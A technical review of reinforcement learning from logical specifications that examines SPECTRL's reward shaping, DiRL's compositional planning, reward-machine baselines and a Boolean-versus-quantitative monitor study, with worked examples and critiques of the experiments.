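- C_u is a bound on the size of closeness, which always lies between −C_u and C_u.
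- C_l is a lower bound on the score of a run that reaches a final state.

In the robot's monitor, the longest path runs from q₁ through q₂ and q₃ to q₄, so D is 3. Let C_u be 12 and C_l be −1. If the robot gets no closer to q than a distance of 5, it stays at depth 0 with a closeness of −4. Its shaped reward is −4 + 24 × (0 − 3) − 1 = −77.

Another robot reaches q, but its fuel register is already at −9, so the monitor cannot leave q₂. With a depth of 1 and a closeness of −9, this run's reward is −9 + 24 × (1 − 3) − 1 = −58. It scores higher than the first run despite its larger shortfall and broken fuel constraint, because depth counts for more than closeness. A successful run keeps its own score, such as 0.4.

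The factor 2C_u gives each depth its own band of rewards:

| Where the run ends | Possible reward |
|---|---|
| depth 0 | −85 to −61 |
| depth 1 | −61 to −37 |
| depth 2 | −37 to −13 |
| final state | −1 or more |

Within a band, a run scores higher the closer it comes to the next transition. This grades failed runs against one another, using the quantitative scores of the atoms. The jump from one band to the next gives credit for subtasks and does not rely on those scores. The final score grades successful runs by their margin.

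### What the ordering theorem guarantees

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one run scores higher than another under the original reward, it also scores higher under the shaped reward. They also prove that if two runs end in non-final monitor states at different depths, the run that ends deeper scores at least as high under the shaped reward.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy always produces the same run, so a correct ranking of runs also gives a correct ranking of policies. Shaping then preserves the optimal policy, and if any policy can satisfy the formula, the optimal one does.

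In a random environment, a reward can rank single runs correctly and still rank policies wrongly by their averages, as with the exponential reward of Aksaray and colleagues. Suppose a careful policy satisfies the formula on 98% of runs, scoring 0.4 on each. On the other 2% it stops 2 short of p and ends at depth 2 with a closeness of −1, which gives −26. Its average is 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 26 = −0.13. A reckless policy always drives through the obstacle between q and p, with its other three registers positive. It never satisfies the formula, but it always reaches q₄ and scores 0, so its average shaped reward is higher than the careful policy's.

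The theorem holds in this example, since 0.4 > 0 > −26. The problem is that the reward for finishing with a violation is only 0.4 lower than the reward for success, while the reward for failing to finish is more than 26 lower.

Unlike the extra terms in potential-based shaping, SPECTRL's partial credit does not cancel, so a failed run keeps it.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define a stricter standard. They call a translation from a specification to a reward optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal under the reward is also optimal for the specification, whatever the environment's transition probabilities. A guarantee about how the reward ranks individual runs does not meet this standard. The robot in the SPECTRL experiments moved with random noise, so the guarantee for deterministic environments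 did not cover it, and the evidence that shaping works there is empirical.

### The robot experiments

The simulated robot moved in a plane at a speed of at most 1 along each axis. It used more fuel when it moved faster or was farther from the vertical axis. Each episode lasted 40 steps and started at (5, 0). The obstacle was a square with corners at (4, 4) and (6, 6), directly between the start and the first target at (5, 10).

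The experiments used augmented random search (ARS) as the learning algorithm. ARS changes the policy's parameters slightly in random directions, compares the total rewards of the resulting episodes, and moves the parameters towards the changes that earned higher rewards. It needs only one number per episode, so it can use SPECTRL's reward directly.

The experiments had four arms:

| Arm | Memory of progress | Partial credit | What it optimises |
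|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRL | monitor state and registers | yes | shaped reward, graded final score |
| SPECTRL without shaping | monitor state and registers | no | graded final score |
| TLTL | none | no | robustness of the whole trajectory |
| Constrained cross-entropy | none | no | an objective with separate constraints |

The TLTL arm also trained policies with ARS, using the robustness reward of Li and colleagues. The constrained cross-entropy method (CCE) is a different learning algorithm that repeatedly samples policies and shifts its sampling toward the best ones that satisfy the constraints.

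All the curves show the satisfaction probability, estimated from sample runs. This is a fairer measure than the robustness that Li and colleagues plotted. The table shows how the two main methods performed on the seven tasks, all of which also required the robot to avoid the obstacle.

| Task | SPECTRL | TLTL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach (5, 10) | near 100% in all five runs | similar in at least some runs, but slower |
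| 2. Task 1 without running out of fuel | near 100% in all five runs | worse |
| 3. Reach (5, 10), then return to (5, 0) | near 100% in all five runs | similar in at least some runs |
| 4. Reach (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | near 100% in all five runs | similar in at least some runs, but slower |
| 5. Task 3, then reach (10, 0) | near 100% in all five runs | poor |
| 6. Task 5, then reach (10, 10) | near 100% in four of five runs | poor |
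| 7. Task 6, then reach a fifth target | near 100% in four of five runs | poor |

CCE did worse when task 2 added a fuel constraint to the obstacle, and it also did poorly on tasks 5 to 7. SPECTRL without shaping could learn only if the random search happened to find a policy that reached a final monitor state. Shaping therefore mattered most on tasks 5 to 7, where the robot would otherwise get no reward until it had completed several subtasks.

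*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) reports that each plotted curve averages three of five runs, leaving out the best and the worst. On tasks 6 and 7, this removes the one SPECTRL run in five that fell short. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often training fails.

The tasks were fairly easy in other respects. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked whether rewarding the straight-line distance to a target could trap the robot behind a barrier. SPECTRL learned to go around the square obstacle, but it was small and the only one, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the robot could get trapped.

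### Cart-pole and longer tasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues also tried a version of cart-pole in which the cart had to move right and then return to its starting point without letting the pole fall. SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and CCE failed. Although the task has two stages, memory may matter less than it did for the robot, because the cart's state includes its velocity and therefore its direction of motion.

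The version of Jothimurugan and colleagues' paper that reviewers saw had no baselines for the cart-pole task. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but singled out the cart-pole results as an issue to fix before publication.

The researchers tested how training time grows with task length by measuring how many sample trajectories SPECTRL needed to reach a given success rate on tasks 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have one to five targets in sequence. They concluded that SPECTRL scales well. But a task with five targets is still short, and Jothimurugan later listed a rapid rise in the number of samples as a major drawback of existing methods for learning from specifications.

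### Why the agents without memory failed

A robot can complete Task 3 without memory, although the task appears to require it. The robot can go up one side of the obstacle and come down the other, so it never has to take two different actions in the same place. Task 5 does require memory, because at (5, 0) the robot must go up if it hasn't yet visited (5, 10) and right if it has. The TLTL agent's policy was a single neural network whose only input was the current state, so it could not choose an action based on whether the robot had visited (5, 10).

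The TLTL agent's failure on task 5 is therefore weak evidence about its reward. The SPECTRL comparison kept Li and colleagues' reward but not their policy, which had made up for the lack of memory by using separate parameters for each time step. One NeurIPS reviewer suggested that adding some history to the state might be enough to fix TLTL. SPECTRL's advantage is that it adds the necessary memory automatically, but a TLTL agent with the same memory would have been a better test of the reward.

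SPECTRL's policy also had a separate neural network for each monitor state. This gave it more parameters than one such network would have, and let it learn each subtask without disturbing what it had learned about the others. SPECTRL and TLTL thus differed in network structure as well as in memory and partial credit.

A later experiment isolated the effect of memory much better. In *DistSPECTRL*, Eappen and Jagannathan (2022) extended SPECTRL to teams of agents and trained them with the same shaped reward, with or without access to the monitor's state. They used a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and gave each trajectory's score as a reward on its last step. The table shows the percentage of the task satisfied after training.

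| Task | Agents see monitor state | Agents do not |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents gather at two points in turn | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Three agents gather at three points in turn | 99.1 | 0 |
| Each agent visits one point by itself, then all gather at two points | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| The previous task, preceded by a choice of two points | 97.3 | 0 |
| The third task in three dimensions | 98.5 | 0 |
| Eight StarCraft II soldiers retreat together, then move into firing range, three times | 86.8 | 0 |

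Both columns use the same reward, so the zeros show that a well-shaped reward can be useless to an agent that cannot tell which stage it has reached. The two high scores without memory match the pattern of task 3 in the original experiments, since some sequences allow a route on which the agents can tell where to go next from their positions alone. These experiments did not test a Boolean reward either.

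### The missing Boolean arm

The best-controlled comparison in the original study is between SPECTRL with and without shaping. Both agents have the same monitor, registers and graded score for finished runs, but only the agent with shaping receives partial credit for unfinished runs. The difference in their results is therefore good evidence that partial credit helps on long tasks.

The comparison cannot show which part of the partial credit helps, because removing the shaping removes both the credit for depth and the closeness term. The agent may have needed only a reward for each completed subtask, or it may also have needed guidance towards the next one. The difference matters for the choice between Boolean and quantitative rewards because only the closeness term comes from quantitative semantics.

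The study also doesn't test whether grading finished runs helps, because none of its four arms uses a plain Boolean reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe such a reward but set it aside as usually too hard to learn from. "SPECTRL without shaping" gives no useful feedback until the robot reaches the end of the monitor, but it still gives one success a reward of 0.4 and another 0.1. It can also distinguish between finished runs that break a constraint by different amounts, so it isn't a Boolean baseline.

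The case for leaving out the Boolean reward is that the robot might have taken far longer to learn from it. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial by the researchers behind SPECTRL, proves that the Boolean reward has the right optimal policies for tasks with a fixed time limit, even in a random environment. The SPECTRL robot had a limit of 40 steps, so a Boolean reward would have avoided the ranking problem of the careful and reckless policies.

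Two more experimental arms would separate these effects. The first would keep the monitor but give a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, which would show what the graded final score adds to the unshaped version. The second would add a fixed reward for each monitor transition, still with no closeness term and no grading of successes. If it learned as quickly as full SPECTRL, memory and subtask credit would explain SPECTRL's success without quantitative semantics. The released code, *spectrl tool*, includes both the robot and the cart-pole experiments, so other researchers could add these arms without rebuilding the system.

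## What did the DiRL experiments show about reward machines?

In the DiRL experiments, learning methods based on reward machines failed on long tasks that DiRL could learn. This doesn't show that Boolean rewards are worse than quantitative ones, because the researchers gave the reward machines continuous rewards. DiRL differed in that it trains a separate policy for each part of a task and plans a route through the parts.

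The team behind SPECTRL presented DiRL in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, keeping the same task language.

### From a specification to a graph

DiRL first turns the specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of the state space, and each edge stands for a subtask: travel from one region to the next while staying safe. The four constructs of the language each have a rule:

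- **achieve b** gives a single edge from the start to the region where b is true.
- **φ ensuring b** keeps the graph of φ and adds b as a safety condition throughout.
- **φ₁; φ₂** connects the end of the first graph to the first subtasks of the second.
- **φ₁ or φ₂** merges the two starting vertices, so the agent can take either branch.

A trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some path from the start of the graph to a final vertex and stays safe on every edge.

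The paper's main example is a robot in a building with a three-by-three grid of rooms. The robot starts in the bottom-left room and must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then go to the top-right room, always avoiding an obstacle on the left side of the building. The graph has four vertices and four edges, with two edges for each route.

The graph contains no information about the building, where walls block the direct path from the bottom-right room to the top-right room. The obstacle makes the top-left room harder to reach, so going to the bottom-right room is the easier first step, but it leads to the worse route.

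### Training and searching together

DiRL chooses a route based on how reliably the robot can complete each edge. If a policy completes an edge with probability P, the edge's length is −log P. Adding lengths along a path corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path has the highest product of success probabilities. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, processes vertices in order of their distance from the start.

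DiRL can't simply train all the policies first and search afterwards. To train a policy from the top-left room to the top-right one, it needs to know where in the top-left room the robot will begin, which depends on the previous policy. It therefore trains policies during the search:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. Run the policies along that path and record where the robot enters the region.
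3. Train a policy for each edge leaving the vertex, with episodes that begin at those entry points.
4. Estimate the success probability of each new policy from sample runs, and convert it to a cost.
5. Repeat until the cheapest unprocessed vertex is a final one, then return the policies along its path.

Suppose the robot reaches the bottom-right room with probability 0.98 and the top-left room with probability 0.9. DiRL processes the bottom-right room first and trains a policy from there to the top-right room. If that policy succeeds only 5% of the time, the route has a cost of 0.02 + 3.00 = 3.02. Reaching the top-left room has a cost of only 0.11, so DiRL processes that room next. If the policy from there succeeds 95% of the time, the route has a cost of 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, and DiRL chooses it. An agent that committed to the easier first subtask would have chosen the bottom-right room instead.

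### The guarantee and its limits

In DiRL, a policy that follows a path ρ with total cost c(ρ) provably satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−c(ρ)). If a path's three edges succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, their costs are 0.051, 0.105 and 0.105, which add up to 0.262. The bound is then e^(−0.262) = 0.77, which is also the product of the three probabilities.

The satisfaction probability can exceed this bound because the product includes only trajectories that complete the planned edges one after another. A robot that does not complete its planned path might still satisfy the specification by taking another.

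The theorem covers only the path DiRL returns, and a better one may exist. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, but here an edge's weight depends on where the robot enters the region. Suppose the robot can enter a room from the east with probability 0.95 or from the west with probability 0.9. It then completes the next subtask 50% of the time from the east side and 90% of the time from the west. DiRL keeps the eastern path because it is more likely to reach the room, but the overall success rate is then 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the western path. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 tutorial that the approach doesn't guarantee optimality.

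Training subtasks separately can also waste effort. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a robot that must visit a red ball and then a blue one behind a locked door. The key is in the room where the robot starts. A policy trained only to reach the red ball gets no reward for picking up the key, so the robot has to go back for it. The paper criticizes methods that train each subtask independently, and DiRL's edge policies have the same weakness.

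### The reward on each edge

By definition, DiRL's edge reward is Boolean: 1 if the trajectory reaches the next region safely and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the researchers replaced it with a shaped reward that uses the quantitative semantics of the atoms. At each step, the robot receives

R_step = score of the target condition + min(0, score of the safety condition),

with both scores taken at the new state. If the target condition is "reach x", the first term is 1 minus the distance to x. The second term is zero while the robot is safe and negative when it is not. Some edges have one safety condition for the first part of the journey and another for the rest. There the robot avoids a penalty by meeting either condition, until it first breaks the earlier one. From then on, only the later condition counts.

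These rewards add up over an episode, so they can favor a different policy from the Boolean reward. Suppose a direct route brings the robot to distances of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from its target but passes through an obstacle for two steps, each with a safety score of −0.5. The total is −5 for distance and −1 for safety, or −6. A safe detour with distances of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 totals −13. The shaped reward therefore favors the unsafe route, while the Boolean reward gives that route 0 and the detour 1.

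The penalty also depends on how the designer scores the safety condition. SPECTRL's score for "avoid O" never falls below zero, so with that score the safety term would never penalise the robot.

DiRL partly protects against this problem. It trains each policy with the shaped reward but calculates each edge's cost from the share of runs that succeed safely. If a policy cuts through the obstacle, its edge gets a high cost, and the search will favor another route if there is one. But this doesn't fix the policy, so if every route needs that edge, the bad training reward still hurts the result.

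### The competing methods

The researchers compared DiRL with SPECTRL, with an agent trained on TLTL robustness, and with two methods that use reward machines. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), which learns a subpolicy for each part of the machine. QRM is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy when it can store a separate value for every state and action, but this guarantee doesn't cover the continuous environments in the DiRL experiments.

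HRM is a hierarchical method. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) explains that it splits the problem into "options", each meant to move the reward machine from one state to another. HRM learns which option to choose by trial and error, whereas DiRL calculates a route.

Both methods also had a variant, marked "+CR", that reuses samples through counterfactual reasoning. After each real step, the agent works out what the machine would have done in a different state. Suppose the coffee robot walks into the office without coffee. It gets no reward, but the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if the machine had been in its "has coffee" state. The agent can learn from both versions. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy.

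The last baseline, R-AVI, is a hierarchical method that also plans over regions. The researchers gave it DiRL's graph. R-AVI requires regions that don't overlap, so they ran it only on some tasks. Its curves plot the probability of reaching the final region, which can overstate how often it satisfied the specification.

| Method | Remembers progress | Separate policies for parts of the task | Plans over the graph |
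|---|---|---|---|
| DiRL | yes | yes | yes |
| R-AVI | yes | yes | yes |
| HRM | yes | yes | no |
| QRM | yes | yes | no |
| SPECTRL | yes | yes | no |
| TLTL | no | no | no |

### Results in the rooms

The robot moved in a continuous plane, choosing its speed and direction at each step. DiRL trained its edge policies in 20-step episodes with augmented random search, the algorithm from the SPECTRL experiments. The researchers gave the baselines longer episodes, in proportion to the longest path in the graph, to allow time for the whole task. All results are averages over 10 runs.

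In the nine-room building, most methods did reasonably well when the task was to reach one of two corners, or to reach the top-left corner while avoiding the obstacle. They had trouble when the choice of corner affected the rest of the task. When the robot had to visit either corner and then the top-right room, R-AVI was the only baseline that learned the task without an obstacle, and no baseline learned it when the obstacle was in the way of the better corner.

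A different semantics would probably not have solved this problem. A Boolean automaton that rewards each completed subtask gives the same reward for reaching either corner, and a quantitative reward based on straight-line distance doesn't account for the walls. The robot needs to find out that one corner leads nowhere useful and change its earlier choice, as DiRL's search does.

The main test set five increasingly long tasks in a sixteen-room building. In each segment of a task, the robot had to reach a diagonally opposite room through one of two corners while avoiding obstacles. The table shows each task's size and how reliable each edge must be, on average, for the whole path to succeed 80% of the time.

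| Task | Edges in the graph | Edges on the path | Success needed per edge | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a segment | 2 | 1 | 80% | some success |
| One segment | 4 | 2 | 89% | some success |
| Two segments | 8 | 4 | 95% | none succeeded |
| Three segments | 12 | 6 | 96% | none succeeded |
| Four segments | 16 | 8 | 97% | none succeeded |

DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, including in a second version of the building with many blocked doors. The number of steps it needed to reach a success rate of 40%, 60% or 80% grew roughly linearly with the number of edges. The averages plotted in Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation stay at about 3 million steps or less, while the learning curves for the longest task run to about 20 million.

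Some of this linear growth comes from the method itself, because DiRL gives every edge the same number of training episodes, so doubling the number of edges roughly doubles the total. The number of episodes per edge didn't have to rise much, which is more informative because longer paths need more reliable policies.

### Results with a robot arm

The second set of experiments used Fetch, a simulated robot arm that picks up a block and moves it. A state has 25 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the block, and an action has four. DiRL trained its edge policies with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The results are averages over five runs.

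The first task was a sequence of four subtasks: move the open gripper above the block, grip the block, lift it and carry it to a random goal. The second used a fixed goal. In the third, the arm had to pick up the block, then choose one of two pairs of goals and visit both goals in that pair in order.

DiRL learned all three tasks, though the third took longer. The baselines, SPECTRL and the reward machine methods, were ineffective. Jothimurugan and colleagues report in their tutorial that the number of samples was under 400,000. The experiments did not include TLTL or R-AVI.

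### Why this is not a test of Boolean rewards

The researchers wrote the reward machines by hand and gave them continuous rewards. They sensibly avoided Boolean rewards because, as they point out, reward machines generated automatically from temporal formulas give sparse rewards. A continuous reward should have made the baselines easier to train. But SPECTRL and TLTL also used quantitative rewards, so no agent in the comparison learned from a plain Boolean reward.

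The poor results could also partly reflect choices made in hand-coding the reward machines. The designer has to decide how much each subtask is worth and how to measure progress towards it, so the results don't apply to every reward machine with the same states.

The experiments are better evidence about decomposition and planning, but they don't cleanly separate the effects of these two either. HRM divides the task into parts but still failed on the longer tasks. R-AVI also plans, and it failed too. The researchers attribute this to R-AVI training every edge policy several times from different starting points, whereas DiRL trains each policy at most once. If they are right, the order of training matters as well as the plan. QRM also uses a different kind of learning algorithm from the random search that DiRL used in the rooms.

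Like the SPECTRL experiments, the DiRL experiments lack Boolean comparisons. They did not include DiRL with its original edge reward, which would show how much the shaped reward contributed, or the same reward machines with a reward only for finishing.

### Restarting in the middle of a task

DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already seen. This is easy in most simulators, but a real robot would have to travel back to the start of the subtask. Restarting this way also makes DiRL's step counts look lower, because the agent doesn't spend any steps getting to the later subtasks.

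The longest sixteen-room task has two edges at each of eight depths. With restarts, one 20-step episode for every edge takes 16 × 20 = 320 steps. If the robot has to complete the earlier subtasks first, and each takes 20 steps, an episode at depth 8 takes 160 steps and the total rises to 1,440, which is 4.5 times as many. Failed attempts along the way would add more. The total would also no longer grow linearly with task length, because the later subtasks in longer tasks take more steps to reach.

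This probably doesn't explain why DiRL won. Multiplying 3 million steps by 4.5 gives about 14 million, which is still within the plotted range for that task. The researchers suggest the same workaround, reaching the start of the next subtask by running the policies already learned, but they did not test it.

### Later reruns

Several later projects built on DiRL's graph. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains edge policies with a guaranteed minimum satisfaction probability, and *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024) also learns a policy for each edge.

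Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared DiRL with QRM again. Their agent had to pick up one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. They trained all the methods with proximal policy optimisation, which removes one difference between the methods in the original comparison. Their method, LSTS, switches between subtasks during training and spends more time on those where the agent is doing well. The table shows averages over 10 trials.

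| Method | Environment steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.7 million | 96% |
| DiRL, stopping each edge once its policy converges | 4.1 million | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.5 million | 94% |
| QRM | 50 million | 5% |

The large gap between DiRL and QRM supports the original finding that dividing up the task helps. The DiRL variant also shows that giving every edge a fixed budget wastes steps, since stopping early saved about a quarter of them.

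LSTS gave its agent a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / 100) for completing the current subtask, so finishing in 20 steps earned 0.82 and finishing in 80 earned 0.28. Failing earned 0, however close the agent came to the target. An agent may therefore not need a distance-based reward once the task is divided into short enough parts. LSTS also reaches later subtasks by running the policies it has already learned, so it doesn't need DiRL's restarts.

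*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) tested DiRL in a building with 100 rooms, using five random seeds. When the walls and target regions were randomised, DiRL satisfied the specification about 20% of the time. The paper's tool, AutoSpec, raised this to about 60% by changing the specification so that any trajectory that satisfies the new one also satisfies the original.

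AutoSpec helps because a Boolean subtask reward is the same for every part of a target region. If part of the region is a trap, an edge policy that enters the trap still gets the full reward, and the next policy can never succeed from there. AutoSpec can find starting points that lead to failure and remove them from the region.

Ambadkar and colleagues did not test reward machines, but they did test LSTS, which did worse than DiRL in their experiments. On a fixed version of the 100-room building, LSTS spread its training over too many subtasks and never completed the later ones. This left AutoSpec with no successful trajectories to work from, whereas with DiRL, AutoSpec raised the success rate from nearly 0% to about 60%.

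## What happens when one task is given both a Boolean and a quantitative monitor?

In the most direct comparison so far, Adalat and Belardinelli wrote both a Boolean and a quantitative monitor for each of 12 environments. Agents trained with the quantitative monitor scored higher in 11 of them, but mostly by a small margin. The two large gaps probably have more to do with problems in the Boolean arm than with its lack of graded rewards.

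### From formula to monitor

The designer supplies one or more formulas, each with a weight ρ. For the Boolean monitor, Adalat and Belardinelli translate each formula into a finite automaton that outputs ρ at every step where the trajectory so far satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise.

The quantitative monitor stores scores from 0 to 1 in registers. It has one register for each atom and each larger part of the formula, including a reward register for the whole formula. After every action, the monitor reads the new state and updates the atoms, then the larger parts from the innermost outwards. The register for "eventually" keeps the highest score so far, and the one for "always" keeps the lowest. The reward for the step is the value of the reward register multiplied by ρ.

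Suppose an atom A scores 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 over four steps, and its Boolean version is true when the score is at least 0.8. With a weight of 1, the monitors give the following rewards.

| Formula | What the register holds | Quantitative reward at steps 1 to 4 | Boolean reward at steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually A | highest score so far | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| always A | lowest score so far | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
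| eventually always A | latest score | 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

"Eventually always A" means that from some point on, A stays true. In a finite episode, this is the same as A being true at the last step. The monitor treats every step as possibly the last, so it gives the latest score as the reward.

A Boolean monitor does not always give sparse rewards. If A is true from the start, the Boolean reward for "always A" is 1 at every step until A fails. In the cart-pole task, for example, the Boolean agent receives a reward of 4 for each step on which the pole has stayed up.

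As written, the register rule for "until" has a flaw. The score of "A until B" should depend on how well A held before B, but the monitor combines the best score of B so far with the lowest score of A so far, including A's scores after B came true. The rule fails on Adalat and Belardinelli's own example, "not a until (a and eventually b)". If a happens at step 2 and b at step 3, the formula is true. But the lowest score of "not a" has been 0 since step 2, so the register for the whole formula stays at 0 and the monitor gives no reward. This contradicts their theorem that the reward register always equals the formula's score.

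The flaw does not affect the experiments, because none of the 12 specifications uses "until" or requires events in a set order. For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about the multi-stage tasks in the SPECTRL and DiRL studies.

The two monitors also give the agent different information about the past. Adalat and Belardinelli define the agent's state as the environment's state plus the monitor's current state, without the monitor's registers. In a Boolean automaton, the current state records progress, such as whether *a* has happened. The quantitative monitor moves through its states in the same order whatever the agent does, so its current state carries no information about progress. If the code follows this definition, an agent trained on "eventually A" cannot observe the highest score so far, although its reward depends on that score. SPECTRL's policies, by contrast,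 could observe their monitors' registers.

### How a safety violation cancels later reward

When a specification has several formulas, the monitor adds up their rewards. The cart-pole specification gives a weight of 2 to "eventually always at the goal position" and 4 to "always balanced". Suppose the cart is halfway to the goal, and the pole has never tilted further than half the permitted angle. The quantitative reward for that step is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The Boolean reward is 4, all of it for balance.

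Safety formulas can override this sum. Adalat and Belardinelli classify a formula as a safety formula if it contains "always" but no "until" or "eventually" (which is a special case of "until"). Once the agent violates one, the monitor gives a fixed reward ζ, which is 0 or negative, for the rest of the episode, whatever the other formulas would have given. This matters most in environments where the episode continues after the violation. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a red light and should not be able to make up for it later.

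Both monitors follow this rule, but it can be much stricter for the Boolean one. A graded formula is violated only when its score reaches 0, while a Boolean formula is violated as soon as its atom misses the threshold. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the graded atom "upright" falls from 1 to 0 as the body tilts from 0 to 0.4 radians. The Boolean version requires this score to be at least 0.99, so a tilt of more than 0.004 radians, about a quarter of a degree, violates "always upright" and cancels all later reward.

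### The experiments

The 12 environments fall into two groups of six. In the first group, the agent moves around a small grid and learns by tabular Q-learning. Adalat and Belardinelli ran each of these experiments 500 times, with 2,000 episodes per run and at most 100 steps per episode. In the second group, the states are continuous and the agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which DistSPECTRL also used. These experiments had 10 runs each, with 500,000 steps per run, or a million for Pendulum.

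The agents cannot be compared by total reward because each monitor assigns rewards on its own scale. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore defined a task completion score between 0 and 1 for each environment. They calculate it at the last step of each episode and never give it to the agent.

The table shows the average completion score as a percentage. The last column gives the result for each environment's own reward. This result is only a point of reference, because these rewards sometimes use information that the monitors lack.

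| Environment | Boolean | Quantitative | Difference | Own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 4.84 | 94.77 | +89.93 | 99.07 |
| Pendulum | 45.03 | 72.11 | +27.08 | 74.39 |
| Bipedal Walker | 7.43 | 14.43 | +7.00 | 16.78 |
| Taxi | 46.50 | 52.76 | +6.26 | 71.19 |
| Mountain Car | 37.04 | 42.28 | +5.24 | 39.82 |
| Cart-pole | 30.92 | 33.34 | +2.42 | 44.67 |
| Lunar Lander | 43.44 | 45.61 | +2.17 | 57.45 |
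| Conveyor Belt | 27.10 | 28.70 | +1.60 | 60.96 |
| Sokoban | 52.00 | 53.15 | +1.15 | 50.23 |
| Cliff Walking | 84.38 | 84.95 | +0.57 | 85.33 |
| Island Navigation | 76.37 | 76.72 | +0.35 | 96.81 |
| Frozen Lake | 62.16 | 58.96 | −3.20 | 58.86 |

### How well the two arms match

A fair comparison of Boolean and quantitative semantics would use the same formulas and weights for both monitors and change only how the atoms are scored. The specifications in Adalat and Belardinelli's appendix often don't meet this standard.

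| Environment | Atoms in the quantitative arm | Other differences between the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | graded | goal has a weight of 50 instead of 10; extra reward for upward speed |
| Pendulum | graded | same formulas, but the Boolean atoms require exact values |
| Bipedal Walker | graded | same formulas, but the Boolean atoms require a graded score of 0.99 |
| Taxi | Boolean | different penalties for mistakes |
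| Mountain Car | graded | extra reward for speed |
| Cart-pole | graded | none |
| Lunar Lander | graded | a soft landing (weight 50) replaces leg contact (weight 20); different penalty for flying out of view |
| Conveyor Belt | graded | extra reward for being near the vase |
| Sokoban | graded | pays for the latest distance to the goal instead of for reaching it at some point |
| Cliff Walking | Boolean | none |
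| Island Navigation | Boolean | none |
| Frozen Lake | Boolean | none |

Four of the quantitative arms use Boolean atoms. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor guide on small grids, because it can draw the agent towards areas full of obstacles. In Cliff Walking they found that graded distances did not help the quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one, so they gave both monitors Boolean atoms. This is a sensible way to build a good monitor, but it means the results table omits a case where grading did not help.

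In Taxi, the agent has to collect a passenger and drop them off at the right place. Neither arm grades its atoms, but their penalties differ. The quantitative specification applies its penalty of 50 to "eventually always (dropping off without a passenger)", which penalizes the agent for each such mistake. The Boolean specification uses "always" alone, so the agent is penalized only if every action so far has been a mistaken drop-off. That formula also has the form of a safety formula, and the agent violates it with its first action that isn't a mistaken drop-off. Taken literally, the safety rule would then cancel the rest of the Boolean agent's reward. The Boolean penalty for flying out of view in Lunar Lander has the same problem. The 6-point gap in Taxi is therefore evidence about how the designers wrote the penalties, not about graded atoms.

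The code for Bipedal Walker probably differs from the printed specification. The task's second atom, "smooth", scores 1 when the robot moves at about 1 metre per second and 0 when it stands still. "Always smooth" takes the lowest score so far, so a robot that starts from rest scores 0 at the first step and can never score higher. Under the safety rule, neither agent should earn any positive reward after that, yet the two agents ended up 7 points apart.

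Cart-pole is the only environment where the two monitors share their formulas and weights, the quantitative atoms are graded, and the Boolean thresholds are reasonable. The quantitative monitor led there by 2.4 points.

### Why the gaps in Acrobot and Pendulum are so large

Acrobot is a pendulum with two links and a motor only at the joint between them. The agent has to swing the free end above a target height. The Boolean monitor gives a reward of −1 per step and 10 for reaching the target, and the agent trained with it scored only 4.84%.

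Sparse reward is an unlikely explanation, because the environment's own reward is just as sparse and PPO scored 99.07% with it. Like the Boolean reward, it subtracts 1 per step until the free end reaches the target and the episode ends, with no credit for partial progress. The Boolean version adds 10 for success, which should only have made it easier to learn from. Something else in the Boolean version, such as a coding mistake, probably caused the failure.

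The quantitative agent's success is also hard to attribute to grading the goal. The graded height is 0 until the free end rises above the fixed joint, so it gives the agent no guidance at first, while the extra reward for upward speed guides it from the first swing. Training an agent with a Boolean goal atom and the same speed term would show how much the graded height contributes.

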